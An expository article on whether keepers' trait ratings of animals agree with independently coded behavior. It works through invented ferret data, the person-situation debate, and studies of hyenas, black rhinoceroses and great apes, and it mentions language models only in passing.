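# Trait Ratings and Independently Recorded Behavior in Animals and Language Models

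## Trait ratings, behavior records and the correlation between them

Animal personality research is the study of lasting differences in behavior between individuals of the same species. Its subjects include chimpanzees, rhesus monkeys, hyenas, rhinoceroses, garter snakes and octopuses. Researchers mainly measure these differences either by asking people who know the animals to rate them on words such as "aggressive" or "curious", or by watching the animals and recording what each one does. If both methods measure the same trait, their results should agree, and psychologists call this agreement convergence. Psychologists debated how closely ratings and behavior converge in humans for about two decades before researchers applied the standards from that debate to other species. Recently the same question has arisen for language models, the programs behind chatbots, which can answer a personality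 questionnaire about themselves and may then behave quite differently when given a task.

### One trait, measured twice

A trait rating is a score given by a person who judges how well an adjective or short description fits an individual. For example, a keeper who has looked after a colony of captive ferrets for a year might be given the word "aggressive", perhaps with a short definition, and asked to rate each ferret from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). She rates them from memory, without counting behaviors, and decides for herself how much weight to give each incident, such as a scuffle at feeding time or the day one of them bit the vet.

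A second person, who has never worked with the colony, sits by the enclosure and tallies every bite and which ferret gave it. She follows a written definition of a bite, such as teeth closing on another ferret's body, excluding play. Her figure of bites per hour is a behavior code, which is a count, duration or latency of a defined act that an observer records on the spot or from video. Latency is the time before an act begins, such as the seconds a ferret waits before it approaches a strange object. Coding requires judgment too, since somebody has to choose bites over chases and decide where play ends, but they do this before the watching starts and apply the same rules to every ferret.

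Trait ratings and behavior records are prone to different errors. A keeper may rate a ferret inaccurately because of a grudge or a reputation the animal earned as a kit. Behavior records can miss the relevant behavior if the observer chooses an afternoon when the animal is sleepy.

### Computing the correlation

Researchers usually compare the two sets of numbers with a correlation coefficient, written *r*, which runs from −1 to +1. It is positive when individuals who score high on one measure tend to score high on the other, negative when they tend to score low on the other, and near zero when the two measures have little or no linear relationship. The figures below are invented.

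| Ferret | Keeper's rating (1–5) | Bites in one hour | Bites per hour, averaged over ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| F | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The average rating is 3 and the average number of bites in the single hour is 2. The calculation starts from each ferret's distance from those averages. For ratings the distances are −2, −1, 0, 0, 1 and 2; for bites they are 0, −1, −2, 2, −1 and 2. Multiplying the two distances for each ferret gives 0, 1, 0, 0, −1 and 4, which add up to 4. Ferret F supplies nearly all of that, because it lies well above average on both measures. The last step divides this sum by a quantity that reflects how spread out the two sets of scores are, so that the result cannot go beyond 1 in either direction:

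*r* = (sum of products) ÷ √(sum of squared rating distances × sum of squared bite distances) = 4 ÷ √(10 × 14) = .34

The keeper's ratings are loosely correlated with the number of bites during the hour. The keeper rated ferrets C and D both a 3, but one bit nobody and the other bit four times.

The correlation *r* depends only on individuals' relative standing, so if every ferret bit twice as often in winter, the correlation with the ratings would be the same in both seasons. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter by the psychologist David Funder (W. W. Norton), gives a human example. Nearly everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but the most talkative person at the party will probably also be the most talkative in the queue. In small groups, *r* is also sensitive to single individuals. Without ferret F, the correlation falls from .34 to −.12. Studies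 of captive animals often have few individuals, so one unusual animal can create or eliminate a correlation.

### Reliability and aggregation

If the observer comes back the next day and finds that ferret A bites most and ferret D hardly at all, her count has low reliability, which is the degree to which repeated or parallel measurements put individuals in the same order. Ratings also have reliability, and researchers commonly check it by asking two keepers to rate the same animals separately. A measure with low reliability cannot correlate strongly with any other measure, even if the trait behind it is real.

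The usual remedy is aggregation: averaging over occasions, situations or raters so that chance variation cancels out. In the table's last column the observer has watched for ten hours instead of one. The products of the distances still add up to 4, but the squared distances for biting now sum to 4 where before they summed to 14, because the hour-to-hour swings have mostly disappeared. The correlation becomes 4 ÷ √(10 × 4), or .63. Nothing about the ferrets or the ratings has changed. (The invented figures make the gain large; in real data it depends on how erratic the single hour was.)

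Real data on people show the same contrast between single moments and averages. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, collected reports on 3,512 moments sampled at random from the lives of 42 people. Single responses were seldom highly consistent, but each person's average level tended to be stable over time and consistent across situations. Because people reported on their own lives and were not observed by someone else, the data carry some of the biases of self-description, but those biases seem unlikely to make averages steady and single moments erratic.

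Aggregation also explains why a rating and a short observation rest on different amounts of evidence. The keeper's rating summarizes a year of watching, while the tally sheet covers one hour. A weak correlation between them may be due more to the short observation than to an inaccurate rating.

### Rating oneself and being rated

Human personality scores most often come from questionnaires that people fill in about themselves. People know their own thoughts and private moments, but they have reasons to look good and may have a poor sense of how others compare. A friend, spouse or colleague sees less of this private side, but has less reason to make the person look good and a better sense of how the person compares with others. Animals cannot fill in questionnaires, so somebody else must rate their traits, and results from human self-ratings do not necessarily apply to them.

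Outside raters can agree for reasons other than the animal's behavior. Two keepers may both rate ferret F as aggressive because they have seen it bite, because they assume that big males are aggressive, or because they have discussed the ferrets with each other. Nobody can distinguish these cases from the ratings alone, and adding a third keeper who shares the assumption only makes the agreement look stronger. Someone who took no part in the rating can provide a separate check by counting bites. If the ferrets rated as aggressive do bite more, shared assumptions are not enough to explain the result unless they happen to be true.

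Even in studies of people, psychologists have often not checked trait ratings against recorded behavior. Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, complained that studies of the "behavioral correlates" of personality frequently compare one questionnaire with another, and warned that the field was inviting a repeat of the criticism it received in 1968.

### Mischel's .30

That criticism came from Walter Mischel, whose book *Personality and Assessment* (1968) reviewed decades of research on traits. Mischel proposed the name "personality coefficient" for correlations between .20 and .30, which he said researchers persistently found when they compared questionnaire trait scores with almost anything measured without a questionnaire. Later writers usually shorten this to the claim that correlations between traits and behavior rarely exceed .30. Richard Nisbett raised that limit to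 .40 in 1980.

*Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) describes a 1929 study in which Theodore Newcomb followed 51 boys through 21 situations at a summer camp, with daily records of behavior such as how much of the time a boy talked at table or played alone. The average correlation of behavior between situations was about .14. If a boy who is outgoing at breakfast is only slightly more likely than the others to be outgoing on the playing field, it is unclear what calling him an extravert predicts.

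Defenders of traits gave two independent replies. The first was aggregation. Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that researchers had been testing traits against single acts, which are unreliable, when they should have been testing them against averages over many occasions. Averages also fit better with what trait words mean, since someone who calls a colleague friendly is seldom predicting what the colleague will do at a particular moment.

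Mischel accepted that averages reveal stable differences between people, but he objected that averaging discards information about the situation, and with it much of what is distinctive about a person. He gave the example of two people with the same overall level of aggression, one of whom bullies those beneath him and is pleasant to those above, while the other does the reverse. In a later summer camp study, his group found that children did have such patterns and kept them over time. One child, for example, would be unusually aggressive when peers approached him to play and unusually mild when an adult told him off. The same could hold for ferrets, if one bites only over food and another only when a stranger picks it up. Biesanz, West and Graziano (1998), in *Moderators of Self-Other Agreement*, raised the related objection that accurate prediction requires knowing how much an individual's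 behavior varies as well as its average.

Funder answers that the patterns are real but much less stable than the averages. He cites work by Marc Fournier and colleagues in which people's general levels of behavior had a stability of around .80 and their situation-by-situation patterns about .30. Some of that gap is expected, because a pattern is the variation left after the average is removed, and part of that variation is error. The average is probably more useful than the pattern to a keeper deciding which ferrets can share a cage, but it may not be to a vet about to pick one up.

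The second reply was that .30 is not small. Robert Rosenthal and Donald Rubin's rule converts a correlation into a rate of correct guesses by adding half the correlation to one half. If half of all ferrets are frequent biters, a coin toss would be right 50 percent of the time, a rating that correlates .30 with biting about 65 percent, and one that correlates .40 about 70 percent. Such ratings would be wrong 30 to 35 times in a hundred, which would be poor for deciding the fate of one animal but quite good for choosing which twenty of a hundred to watch more closely.

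The other way is to ask how well the situation predicts behavior, since the psychologists who dismissed traits held that the situation was the stronger force. In 1983, Funder and Daniel Ozer took some of the most famous experiments in social psychology, on attitude change, helping strangers and obedience, and converted the results to correlations. Ignoring signs, these fell between .36 and .42. A later review cited in the W. W. Norton chapter put the typical effect of a situation at only .21. So the personality coefficient was no worse than the typical correlation for situations. The comparison does not show that .30 is enough for any given purpose, and it does not help a study whose correlation is .10.

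Funder also notes that if many separate causes shape a behavior, no one of them can correlate with it very strongly, and that .30 to .40 may be near the most a single trait could reach.

### Three criteria, applied to animals

In 1988 Douglas Kenrick and Funder summed up the debate about human personality as a set of conditions that any claim about traits should meet. Gosling and Vazire (2002) applied these conditions to animals in *Are we barking up the right tree?* Independent observers must agree about the individuals they rate, and their ratings must predict behavior and real-world outcomes. The ratings must also reflect attributes of the individuals rather than the raters' own theories about which traits belong together.

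As evidence of agreement, they cited 21 rating studies with an average correlation between observers of .52, close to the roughly .50 typical when people rate other people. Their main evidence on the raters' theories was that researchers who recorded only behavior, without using trait words, found groupings similar to those in ratings. They considered the condition about theories provisionally met.

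Some studies test whether trait ratings predict recorded behavior. In a study by Kathy Carlstead and colleagues, black rhinoceroses that zookeepers rated as more fearful took longer to approach an unfamiliar object. John Capitanio found that rhesus macaques rated as more sociable engaged in more friendly contact, and that confidence ratings were positively correlated with aggressive acts. In both studies, the behavior is related in meaning to the trait, so a reader can judge whether the link makes sense, and an observer can record the behavior without judging the animal's character. Gosling and Vazire add that correlations in this literature often exceed .30 even when the behavior is a single specific act, the case that gave researchers studying humans the most trouble. However, they do not give the sizes of the rhinoceros and macaque correlations, and they say that few studies had tested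 the point.

The animal correlations are also not quite comparable with Mischel's. His .20 to .30 came from questionnaires, which people mostly fill in about themselves. The animal figures come from raters who have known the animals for a long time, in captive groups whose members live under much the same conditions. A higher correlation in ferrets or macaques might mean that their traits are more consistent than ours, or only that keepers can judge an animal's traits better than people can judge their own.

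Gosling and Vazire also give weight to outcomes other than behavior. Capitanio and colleagues exposed macaques to the simian immunodeficiency virus, a relative of HIV, and the more sociable animals had a stronger immune response. Many correlations between ratings and behavior may arise because the two measures overlap in content. For example, "aggressive" and "bites often" mean nearly the same thing. "Sociable" and an immune response don't overlap in this way, so this result avoids that problem.

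In Nadja Wielebnowski's study, observers rated cheetahs that had not bred as more tense and fearful than cheetahs that had, and the two groups did not differ on other traits. This evidence is suggestive but weaker, because people who work with cheetahs usually know which ones have bred, and that knowledge could affect their ratings. Steffen Hansen's experiments give good reason to think that fearfulness in mink is a real and heritable trait. He selected mink for fearful reactions to human contact, and after five or six generations 90 percent of the fearful line reacted that way, compared with fewer than 30 percent before. The experiments leave open whether a keeper with a rating form would have picked out the same mink.

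Gosling and Vazire therefore called the condition about prediction provisionally met and asked for more research. One of their examples was Gosling's own work on spotted hyenas, in which ratings of assertiveness were associated with dominance rank and sex. Anyone who has spent months with a hyena clan knows which animals are dominant, so the value of the association with rank depends on how independently the raters and the people recording rank worked.

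## Keeping raters and coders independent: the spotted hyena study

A trait rating and a behavior record can be checked against each other only if they come from separate sources. Psychologists call it criterion contamination when the measure used to check a rating already reflects the raters' own judgment. To prevent this, researchers usually keep raters and coders blind to each other's scores. This is hard with animals because few people know them well, and those same people often do most of the work.

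### How a rating leaks into its own check

Ratings contaminate a behavioral measure most directly when they are added to it. In the invented ferret data, the keeper's ratings of aggressiveness correlated .34 with the number of bites in one hour. Suppose she also rated each ferret on "fierce" and gave it the same score as on "aggressive", and a researcher who wanted a fuller measure of aggression added the "fierce" scores to the bite counts. The totals for ferrets A to F would be 3, 3, 3, 7, 5 and 9, and their correlation with the "aggressive" ratings would be .78. The correlation would be higher because the totals include the keeper's ratings, so the researcher would partly be correlating her opinion with itself.

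A rater's impressions can also leak into the behavior counts through the coder's judgment, most obviously when one person both rates and codes. Ferret F may close its teeth on another ferret's neck in a way that could be either a bite or rough play. A keeper who thinks F is aggressive will probably record a bite, and she may count the same act as play when gentle ferret A does it, without being dishonest. The ferrets in the example each bit between zero and four times, so two or three such decisions could produce a correlation. The same thing can happen if someone else does the counting but has seen the ratings or heard the keeper's stories.

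Sometimes raters and coders are different people who watch the same events. If the keeper watches the observation hour and fills in her form afterwards, an unusual afternoon affects both her rating and the coded behavior. Ferret D might be a calm animal that somebody has just woken. It bites four times, the keeper gives it a higher rating, and the correlation rises for a reason that would not recur the next day.

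Finally, raters may already know the outcome used to check their ratings, as people who work with cheetahs usually know which ones have bred. A keeper who believes that high-ranking animals are assertive could rate the animals' assertiveness in rank order without having noticed anything else about them. She can reasonably use what she knows about rank, but rank is then not new evidence, so its agreement with her ratings does not confirm them.

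The table orders designs from least to most independent. The order of the middle rows is debatable, and a study that uses more than one check can appear in several rows.

| Design | What the rating and its check share |
|---|---|
| The check includes a rating | The raters' own scores |
| One person rates and codes | That person's opinion of each animal |
| Raters know the outcome, such as rank or breeding record | The raters' beliefs about what goes with the outcome |
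| Raters watch the events that others code, as in dog studies that take both from one video | The accidents of that occasion |
| Different people rate and code on different evidence, without stated blinding | Possibly the animal's reputation |
| Raters and coders are blind to each other's scores, as in one study of great apes | Only the animal, as far as the researchers can arrange it |

### Gosling's hyenas

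Gosling (1998), in *Personality Dimensions in Spotted Hyenas (Crocuta crocuta)*, collected ratings of the animals and compared them with dominance, sex, age and appearance. The study contains no behavior codes, though a reader could easily assume it does because Gosling and Vazire cited it as support for the claim that ratings predict behavior and outcomes.

Spotted hyenas live in clans headed by an alpha female, and cubs inherit their mothers' rank. High-ranking females and their young eat first. Gosling studied 34 hyenas, 20 of them female, that lived in groups of two to five at a research station of the University of California, Berkeley. Four observers, who had known the hyenas for 6.3 years on average, rated each one on 44 traits from 1 to 5, drawing on all their past experience with it. They worked separately over 26 weeks, each rating the hyenas in a different random order, and Gosling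 told them not to discuss the animals' personalities during that time.

Three experts on hyenas chose the traits from lists in earlier research on animals and humans and added some of their own. They and three of the four raters then defined each trait by what hyenas do. "Aggressive" meant frequent displays, threats, chasing and biting of group members. "Scapegoating" meant that a hyena under attack joins its attacker against a third animal. The raters judged from memory how well each description fitted, and nobody counted bites or chases. The definitions do resemble a coding sheet, which may explain some of the confusion about the study.

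The raters agreed fairly well. Gosling measured the reliability of their pooled ratings with coefficient alpha, which is near 0 when raters order the animals in unrelated ways and 1 when they agree perfectly. The median across the traits was .71, with .90 for "aggressive" and only .05 for "curious". He then grouped the traits into components, summary scores that combine traits that vary together. Five components accounted for 77 percent of the variation in the ratings: Assertiveness, Excitability, Human-Directed Agreeableness, Sociability and Curiosity. Assertiveness included "argumentative", "bold", "confident" and the opposite of "fearful". Thirty-four animals is a small sample for grouping 44 traits, and Gosling asked for replications.

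In the doctoral dissertation *Variation Among Free-Living Spotted Hyenas in Three Personality Traits*, Shaw (2012) questions whether the raters were independent. They had worked together closely and had probably discussed the hyenas in detail before the study began, and striking incidents may have weighed too heavily in their memories. The objection is reasonable, because a 26-week ban on discussion could not erase the effect of six years of conversation. But it doesn't explain why the raters disagreed about which hyenas were curious, since shared stories might have produced agreement on that trait too. Gosling attributes the disagreement to the hyenas' similar scores on such traits, which left little variation for the raters to agree about.

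### The correlation of .84

Gosling suspected that the 44 ratings might all reflect a single judgment, with observers giving dominant animals high marks on whatever seemed to go with dominance. To test this, he built a dominance index from each animal's rank in its own group, the observers' ratings of "dominant", and their reverse-scored ratings of "submissive". The index correlated .84 with Assertiveness.

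The .84 correlation between Assertiveness and the index is badly contaminated as evidence that Assertiveness ratings predict how hyenas behave, because two of the three parts of the index came from the same four people who rated Assertiveness. The definitions of "aggressive" and "dominant" also overlap, since both mention threatening other animals. Gosling does not report how Assertiveness correlated with rank alone. The index had an alpha of .94, which implies that its three parts correlated about .84 with each other on average, so rank was clearly related to the dominance ratings. But if the two dominance ratings each correlated .86 with Assertiveness and rank only .66, the index would still correlate .84 with Assertiveness (assuming that the three parts carry equal weight). A correlation of .66 with rank would be large by the standards of this field, but it would not be an independent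 check either, because the observers knew the hierarchy.

The sex difference is cleaner in one respect, because a hyena's sex doesn't depend on anyone's rating. Sex correlated .60 with Assertiveness, and on "confident" females averaged 3.9 and males 2.5. The pattern remained when Gosling left out the 11 animals that researchers had castrated, ovariectomized or treated with drugs that block male hormones. However, the observers knew each animal's sex, and people who work with spotted hyenas expect females to be more assertive, as Gosling did. When he statistically removed the effect of sex from the ratings, he found almost the same five components, so sex differences did not create them. But the observers could still have rated some females by what they expect of females.

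Counts of aggression in other hyenas suggest that this expectation is accurate, at least on average. Shaw cites work by Page Van Meter in which females directed aggression at other hyenas almost three times as often as males did. This supports the average sex difference in Gosling's ratings, but it doesn't show whether the observers could tell a more assertive female from a less assertive one.

### What the other four scales add

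The other four scales correlated weakly with the dominance index (.02 for Excitability, −.04 for Sociability, −.16 for Curiosity and −.19 for Human-Directed Agreeableness). Their correlations with sex ranged from −.26 to .05. None of these correlations was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily produce values of that size.

If the observers had merely been translating rank into adjectives, the hyenas they considered dominant would have stood out on all five scales. The index includes the observers' own dominance ratings, so it should correlate strongly with any scale that was really measuring dominance, and for four scales it did not. Including those ratings also means that the .84 correlation is not an independent check on Assertiveness. Gosling tested age and appearance in the same way and found no significant result for any scale.

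The null results have limits too. With 34 animals, a true correlation anywhere between about −.34 and .34 could easily show up as zero. Excitability's correlation with appearance was −.34, just short of significance, so scruffy hyenas may have seemed more excitable. When Gosling looked at traits individually, males scored higher than females on "nervous" and "high strung", which belong mainly to Excitability. The null result for Curiosity is the hardest to interpret, because three of its main traits were among the four on which the observers agreed least, and ratings that unreliable could hardly correlate with dominance.

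The results make it likely that the observers had something other than dominance in mind when they rated sociability. But a scale can be unrelated to rank and still describe the animals inaccurately. Finding out whether hyenas with high sociability scores spent more time in company would require someone to record which hyenas lay next to each other.

Gosling thought that pooling ratings from several observers who knew the animals well was a good answer to the subjectivity of any one observer, and he doubted that recording acts is automatically better. His example was the Yerkes chimpanzee laboratory, where staff recorded specific acts for two years but found it more useful, before entering a cage, to know that a chimpanzee was "aggressive". He nevertheless wrote that future research should test whether observers' ratings converge with objective indexes of behavior, and he cited a 1996 study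 of aggression and play in infant hyenas as an example of such indexes. One of its authors, Jason Hawk, appears to be the same person Gosling thanks for rating the hyenas, which shows how easily the rater and the coder can be the same person in a small research colony.

### Rhinoceros keepers and filmed tests

Carlstead, Mellen and Kleiman (1999), in *Black Rhinoceros (Diceros bicornis) in U.S. Zoos*, came closer to such a test. They mailed questionnaires to keepers at 19 zoos, who rated 60 black rhinoceroses, about 70 percent of the captive population in the United States. For each animal, the researchers used the ratings of the keeper who spent the most time with it. They kept 14 of the original 52 behaviors and attributes, mainly those on which keepers differed least, and grouped them into six traits, including Fear, Friendly to Keeper and Dominant.

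Trained researchers then visited the zoos of 53 of the animals and filmed each one, where possible alone, in a slightly unfamiliar situation. After 15 minutes the keeper put a traffic cone into the enclosure, and 20 minutes later a brick wrapped in a paper towel. The researchers had scented the towel with urine from a female rhinoceros that was not in the study. One researcher watched all the tapes and recorded how often and how long each behavior occurred, and how long the animal took to touch the cone and the towel.

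Keepers rated the animals from daily contact, and a researcher coded behavior from about an hour of film. The keeper who brought in the cone was at the test, and the paper does not state whether keepers filled in their forms before or after it. Nor does it state that the researcher was unaware of the ratings when coding the tapes. Neither problem seems very damaging for the latencies, because months or years of contact should outweigh one test in a keeper's mind, and timing when a rhinoceros touches a towel takes little judgment.

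Rhinoceroses with higher Fear ratings took longer to touch the scented towel (*r* = .35). For the cone the correlation was only .13, which is not significant, although the animals rated as fearful did spend less time with it (−.30). The result that later writers summarize as slowness to approach an unfamiliar object therefore depends on the object. One possible reason is that most of the Fear score came from keepers choosing, from pairs of words such as "timid", "anxious" and "curious", the one that better described the animal around other rhinoceroses. A strange rhinoceros's urine may be closer to what they had in mind than a traffic cone is. (The remainder of the score was a rating of how much the animal slept, which probably did not sharpen it.)

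The test situation can also matter even when ratings and behavior scores are kept independent. Rhinoceroses rated higher on Friendly to Keeper touched the cone sooner (−.36) and spent more time with it (.37). Carlstead and colleagues took this as support for the ratings, and it may be. But the keeper had just carried the cone in, so a rhinoceros that comes when its keeper calls had a reason to approach that had little to do with how it treats new objects in general.

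The researchers computed 48 correlations between the six traits and eight recorded behaviors. Twelve were significant at the .05 level, where chance alone would produce about two or three. The researchers did not adjust for the number of tests and described the analysis as exploratory. The keepers' ratings and the filmed behavior are probably related, but it is less certain that any particular one of the twelve correlations would hold up in a second set of tests. The twelve ranged from .26 to .39 in absolute value, close to the range that Mischel had named for people.

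Agreement between keepers is harder to judge than the paper suggests. The measure of agreement, which ranges from 0 to 1, averaged .62 for the 21 rhinoceroses rated by at least three people. It compares how the raters ordered the 14 behaviors for each animal, not how they ordered the animals. Keepers would therefore agree quite well even if they only described a typical rhinoceros, which allows touching and seldom makes chewing motions.

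The same study reports a much higher correlation with a much weaker safeguard, since the keepers knew which pairs had bred. In 29 breeding pairs, the more the keepers rated the female as dominant over the male, the more calves the pair had produced per year together (*r* = .75). Carlstead and colleagues argue that keepers were unlikely to be applying preconceptions about types of rhinoceros, since most of them knew only a few animals. Yet they also mention a saying among zoo staff that an older female with a younger male makes a good pair, and a keeper who knew only one pair could still apply that saying to it. A second survey two years later gives the ratings some support, because males rated lower on Dominant again had better breeding records (−.39, against −.59 the first time), but the keepers knew the records then too. The .75 may reflect something true about how rhinoceroses breed, but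 because the keepers knew the outcome, it is weaker support for their accuracy than the .35 for the towel.

### Behavior codes from wild hyenas

Many records of hyena behavior of the kind Gosling wanted now exist, though for different hyenas. Shaw used the Mara Hyena Project's observations of one clan in Kenya between 1988 and 2009. Project members knew each animal by its spots, watched from vehicles in the mornings and evenings, and wrote down particular acts as they happened. Shaw built codes for three traits from these notes.

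| Trait | Behavior code | Did individuals differ consistently? |
|---|---|---|
| Boldness | Closest distance to a lion in each encounter, ranked against the other hyenas present | Females yes, males no |
| Aggressiveness | Strength of each aggressive act, from 1 (a movement as if to bite) to 3 (a biting attack); number of acts per session | Strength yes, in both sexes; number no |
| Sociability | Number of greetings that the hyena began, by lifting its leg to another, per session | Yes, in both sexes |

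Shaw also calculated repeatability, the share of variation in a behavior that is due to lasting differences between individuals. It was about .07 for boldness and for the strength of aggression over food, and about .03 for the strength of aggression elsewhere. Boldness also varied with the situation. Hyenas went closer to lions when there was food or when they outnumbered the lions by more, and stayed farther away when a male lion was present. Single encounters therefore reveal little about which hyena is bold. Lifetime averages were more informative. Shaw estimated that genetic differences accounted for 26 percent of the variation in lifetime rates of aggression over food and 32 percent in other situations, so those rates could not have been mostly noise.

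Shaw's results would complicate any comparison with a single rating of "aggressive", because females that attacked fiercely over food were not necessarily the ones that attacked fiercely elsewhere. A researcher would have to choose which code the adjective should match. Her boldness results loosely agree with Gosling's ratings at Berkeley. Shaw's higher-ranking females went closer to lions, and Gosling's "bold" belonged to the component associated with dominance. But the two studies involved different animals, and Shaw points to a motive unrelated to character, since high-ranking females get to eat whatever the group takes from the lions.

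Others have tested wild hyenas experimentally. Watts, Blankenship and colleagues (2010), in *Responses of spotted hyenas to lions reflect individual differences in behavior*, played recordings of lion roars and found that some individuals took more risks than others. Greenberg and Holekamp, in *Human disturbance affects personality development in a wild carnivore*, adapted standard experiments from research on captive animals to compare 72 young hyenas from areas with high and low human activity. Neither team collected trait ratings. No study seems to have compared trait ratings with behavior codes for the same hyenas, although one may exist in a thesis or a less accessible journal.

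A study of this kind in Kenya would have difficulty keeping the ratings independent of the behavior codes. The people who know the clan best are the ones who recorded its bites and greetings, so their ratings would draw on the same events as the codes. Researchers could reduce the overlap by having observers from one set of years rate the hyenas and taking the codes from years when other people were observing. The influence of rank would be harder to remove, because everyone on the project knows each hyena's rank. Shaw's codes partly allow for this. She counted only aggression toward lower-ranking animals and divided by the number of such animals present when calculating rates, so a high-ranking hyena did not score higher simply because it had more animals to attack.

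## Adjectives, behavior descriptions and measured behavior in great apes

Uher and Asendorpf (2008), in *Personality assessment in the Great Apes*, compared keepers' ratings of 20 apes at Leipzig Zoo with recorded behavior, a comparison that is missing for hyenas. They also varied the wording of the rating questions. A keeper can judge whether an ape "is very curious" or whether it often handles new objects for a long time. Both judgments are trait ratings, but the second refers to particular acts.

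### Three methods and twenty apes

The researchers used three methods to assess 17 traits in each of five bonobos, five chimpanzees, five gorillas and five orangutans, aged 7 to 31.

The researchers measured behavior in 14 laboratory tests and in two group settings, one just before the afternoon feeding and one during the afternoon. Uher recorded all of it, mostly from video, and a second observer independently recorded a fifth of the sessions. Their records agreed closely (median alpha .96). The recordings yielded 76 behavior codes, such as the number of seconds an ape took to accept a grape from a masked stranger. Most tests ran four to six times over two periods within 50 days, and the researchers averaged the results. One ape of each species took part only in the group observations, so the test results come from 16 animals.

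Ten keepers who had worked with the apes for between 2.5 and 30 years took part, and four or five of them rated each ape on 51 statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Thirty-four statements described an act in a particular situation, using verbs and no adjectives. Uher and Asendorpf call the scores on these statements behavior ratings, but "description ratings" is less easily confused with recorded behavior. The other 17 each contained a single undefined adjective, such as "is very gluttonous". Gosling's hyena raters had used adjectives accompanied by descriptions of what hyenas do.

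The keepers and the observers were blind to each other's assessments, except that some keepers assisted in two of the tests. In one, a familiar keeper played with the ape, and in the other, two apes competed for a piece of banana. This hardly matters for most traits, but the dominance measure came only from the banana test, so some keepers may have seen the behavior that the researchers later compared with the keepers' dominance ratings.

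Keepers agreed with one another about equally well on behavior descriptions (mean alpha .81) and adjectives (mean alpha .83). They agreed more about traits that the apes had more opportunity to show at the research center. Uher and Asendorpf take this as a sign that the agreement came from watching the apes and not only from talking about them. That is plausible, though keepers probably also talk more about behavior they often see.

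### Curiosity, from the test to the correlation

Uher, Asendorpf and Call (2008), in *Personality in the behaviour of great apes*, measured curiosity by putting a small unfamiliar object, such as a plastic duck or a fluffy ball, in a corner of the cage where the ape could not see it before entering. They kept the object under 10 centimeters because larger ones can frighten apes. They timed everything the ape did with it over ten minutes. The apes spent about two and a half minutes with the object on average, with large differences between animals.

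In a second test, the apes received ordinary apple slices alternating with oddly shaped and colored food, such as blue heart-shaped slices of pear and marshmallow mice. The researchers recorded how soon an ape touched the strange food, how long it handled the food, and whether it ate or rejected it, which some apes did by throwing it out of the cage.

The measures were in different units, such as seconds and percentages, so the researchers converted each one into the number of standard deviations between the ape and the group average. They reversed measures on which a high number meant little curiosity, such as the share of food rejected, and averaged everything into one score per ape. Four of the five measures concerned food, so this score mainly reflects interest in strange food. Scores from the different curiosity situations correlated only .18 on average, so an ape that was interested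 in a blue pear was not necessarily interested in a plastic duck.

Raters assessed curiosity with one adjective statement, that the ape "is very curious", and two behavior descriptions. The first description was that the ape "often touches new objects (e.g. enrichment items) at great length". The second was that it mostly ignores novel food, which the researchers scored in reverse.

Measured curiosity correlated .72 with the description ratings and .55 with the adjective ratings, and the two kinds of rating correlated .68 with each other. All three correlations are high for the field, but the descriptions had an advantage because keepers rating them were, in effect, predicting how the ape would do in the tests. One description closely matches the duration that the researchers timed in the object test, and the other matches the rejections they counted in the food test.

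### Seventeen traits

| Trait | What the researchers measured | Measured behavior with description ratings | Measured behavior with adjective ratings | The two ratings with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness to youngsters | Contact, grooming, play and closeness with young apes | .76 | .67 | .88 |
| Dominance | Banana pieces won, and how often and how fast the ape reached for them | .73 | .61 | .88 |
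| Curiosity | Interest in new food and objects | .72 | .55 | .68 |
| Anxiousness | Climbing off the floor; slowness or refusal to take food | .69 | .12 | .21 |
| Friendliness to conspecifics (apes of the same species) | Grooming others and body contact | .63 | −.06 | .00 |
| Vigilance | Pieces of hidden food found | .33 | −.15 | .69 |
| Published mean of all 17 traits | | .56 | .35 | .71 |

The published means differ slightly from those calculated from the 17 published correlations. Averaging the correlations by the procedure that Uher and Asendorpf name, which gives extra weight to correlations near 1, produces .59, .36 and .75. A plain average gives .58, .34 and .64. The differences are small, and the mean correlation between measured behavior and adjectives is the lowest in every set.

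The description ratings were closer to measured behavior than the adjective ratings for all 17 traits, though by only .01 for persistence and distractibility. Anxiousness, vigilance, aggressiveness to humans, and friendliness to humans and to conspecifics account for about two thirds of the total gap. For the other twelve traits, the gap averages about .10. Most adjectives therefore did nearly as well as the descriptions, and a few did much worse.

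Friendliness to conspecifics is the clearest case in which adjective ratings failed to match behavior. The keepers' descriptions matched what the apes did, but their answers to the adjective statement were unrelated to either. Uher and Asendorpf find this puzzling, since one would expect a friendly ape to groom others and sit in contact with them. They note that the most widely used adjective list for primates defines "gentle" as responding to others "in an easy, kind manner", and that nobody knows whether raters who use it have grooming in mind. The keepers may also have meant something the researchers did not measure. Uher and colleagues could not record aggression between apes during the afternoon observations, and a keeper might call an ape friendly because it rarely starts fights.

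For vigilance, the keepers' two ratings agreed with each other but hardly with the measured behavior. The researchers hid ten pieces of food on the rims of the cage frame or stuck them to the walls with honey, and counted how many the ape found in ten minutes. Perhaps the keepers thought of a vigilant ape as one that watches for trouble, while the test rewarded searching for food. Having three methods helps to show which one disagrees with the others. The rhinoceros study, with one set of ratings and one set of films, could not show this. But the same keepers gave both ratings, so their agreement doesn't show that the test was at fault.

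### What keepers meant by "excitable"

Uher and Asendorpf intended the trait of arousability to cover excitement in general, but measured arousal correlated only .28 with the description ratings and .18 with the adjective "excitable". They then separated the situations in which the apes waited for food from those in which something strange happened. In one feeding situation, an experimenter spent three minutes cutting fruit into a bowl in front of the ape. In one strange situation, the experimenter came in wearing a rubber mask of an elderly man, a black wig and yellow rubber boots, and silently held out grapes. In another, a recording of a French news program suddenly began to play. The researchers looked for signs of arousal such as hair standing on end, scratching and, in the feeding situations, rocking and pacing.

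| Arousal measured in | Description ratings | Adjective "excitable" |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding situations | .60 | .07 |
| Strange situations | −.22 | .42 |

As expected, the description ratings matched arousal before feeding, because the descriptions mentioned only feeding. The adjective specified no situation, so the keepers could think of any kind of excitement, and their adjective ratings correlated with how the apes reacted to strange events. Uher and Asendorpf conclude that an adjective can have a meaning for raters that is not obvious from the word itself.

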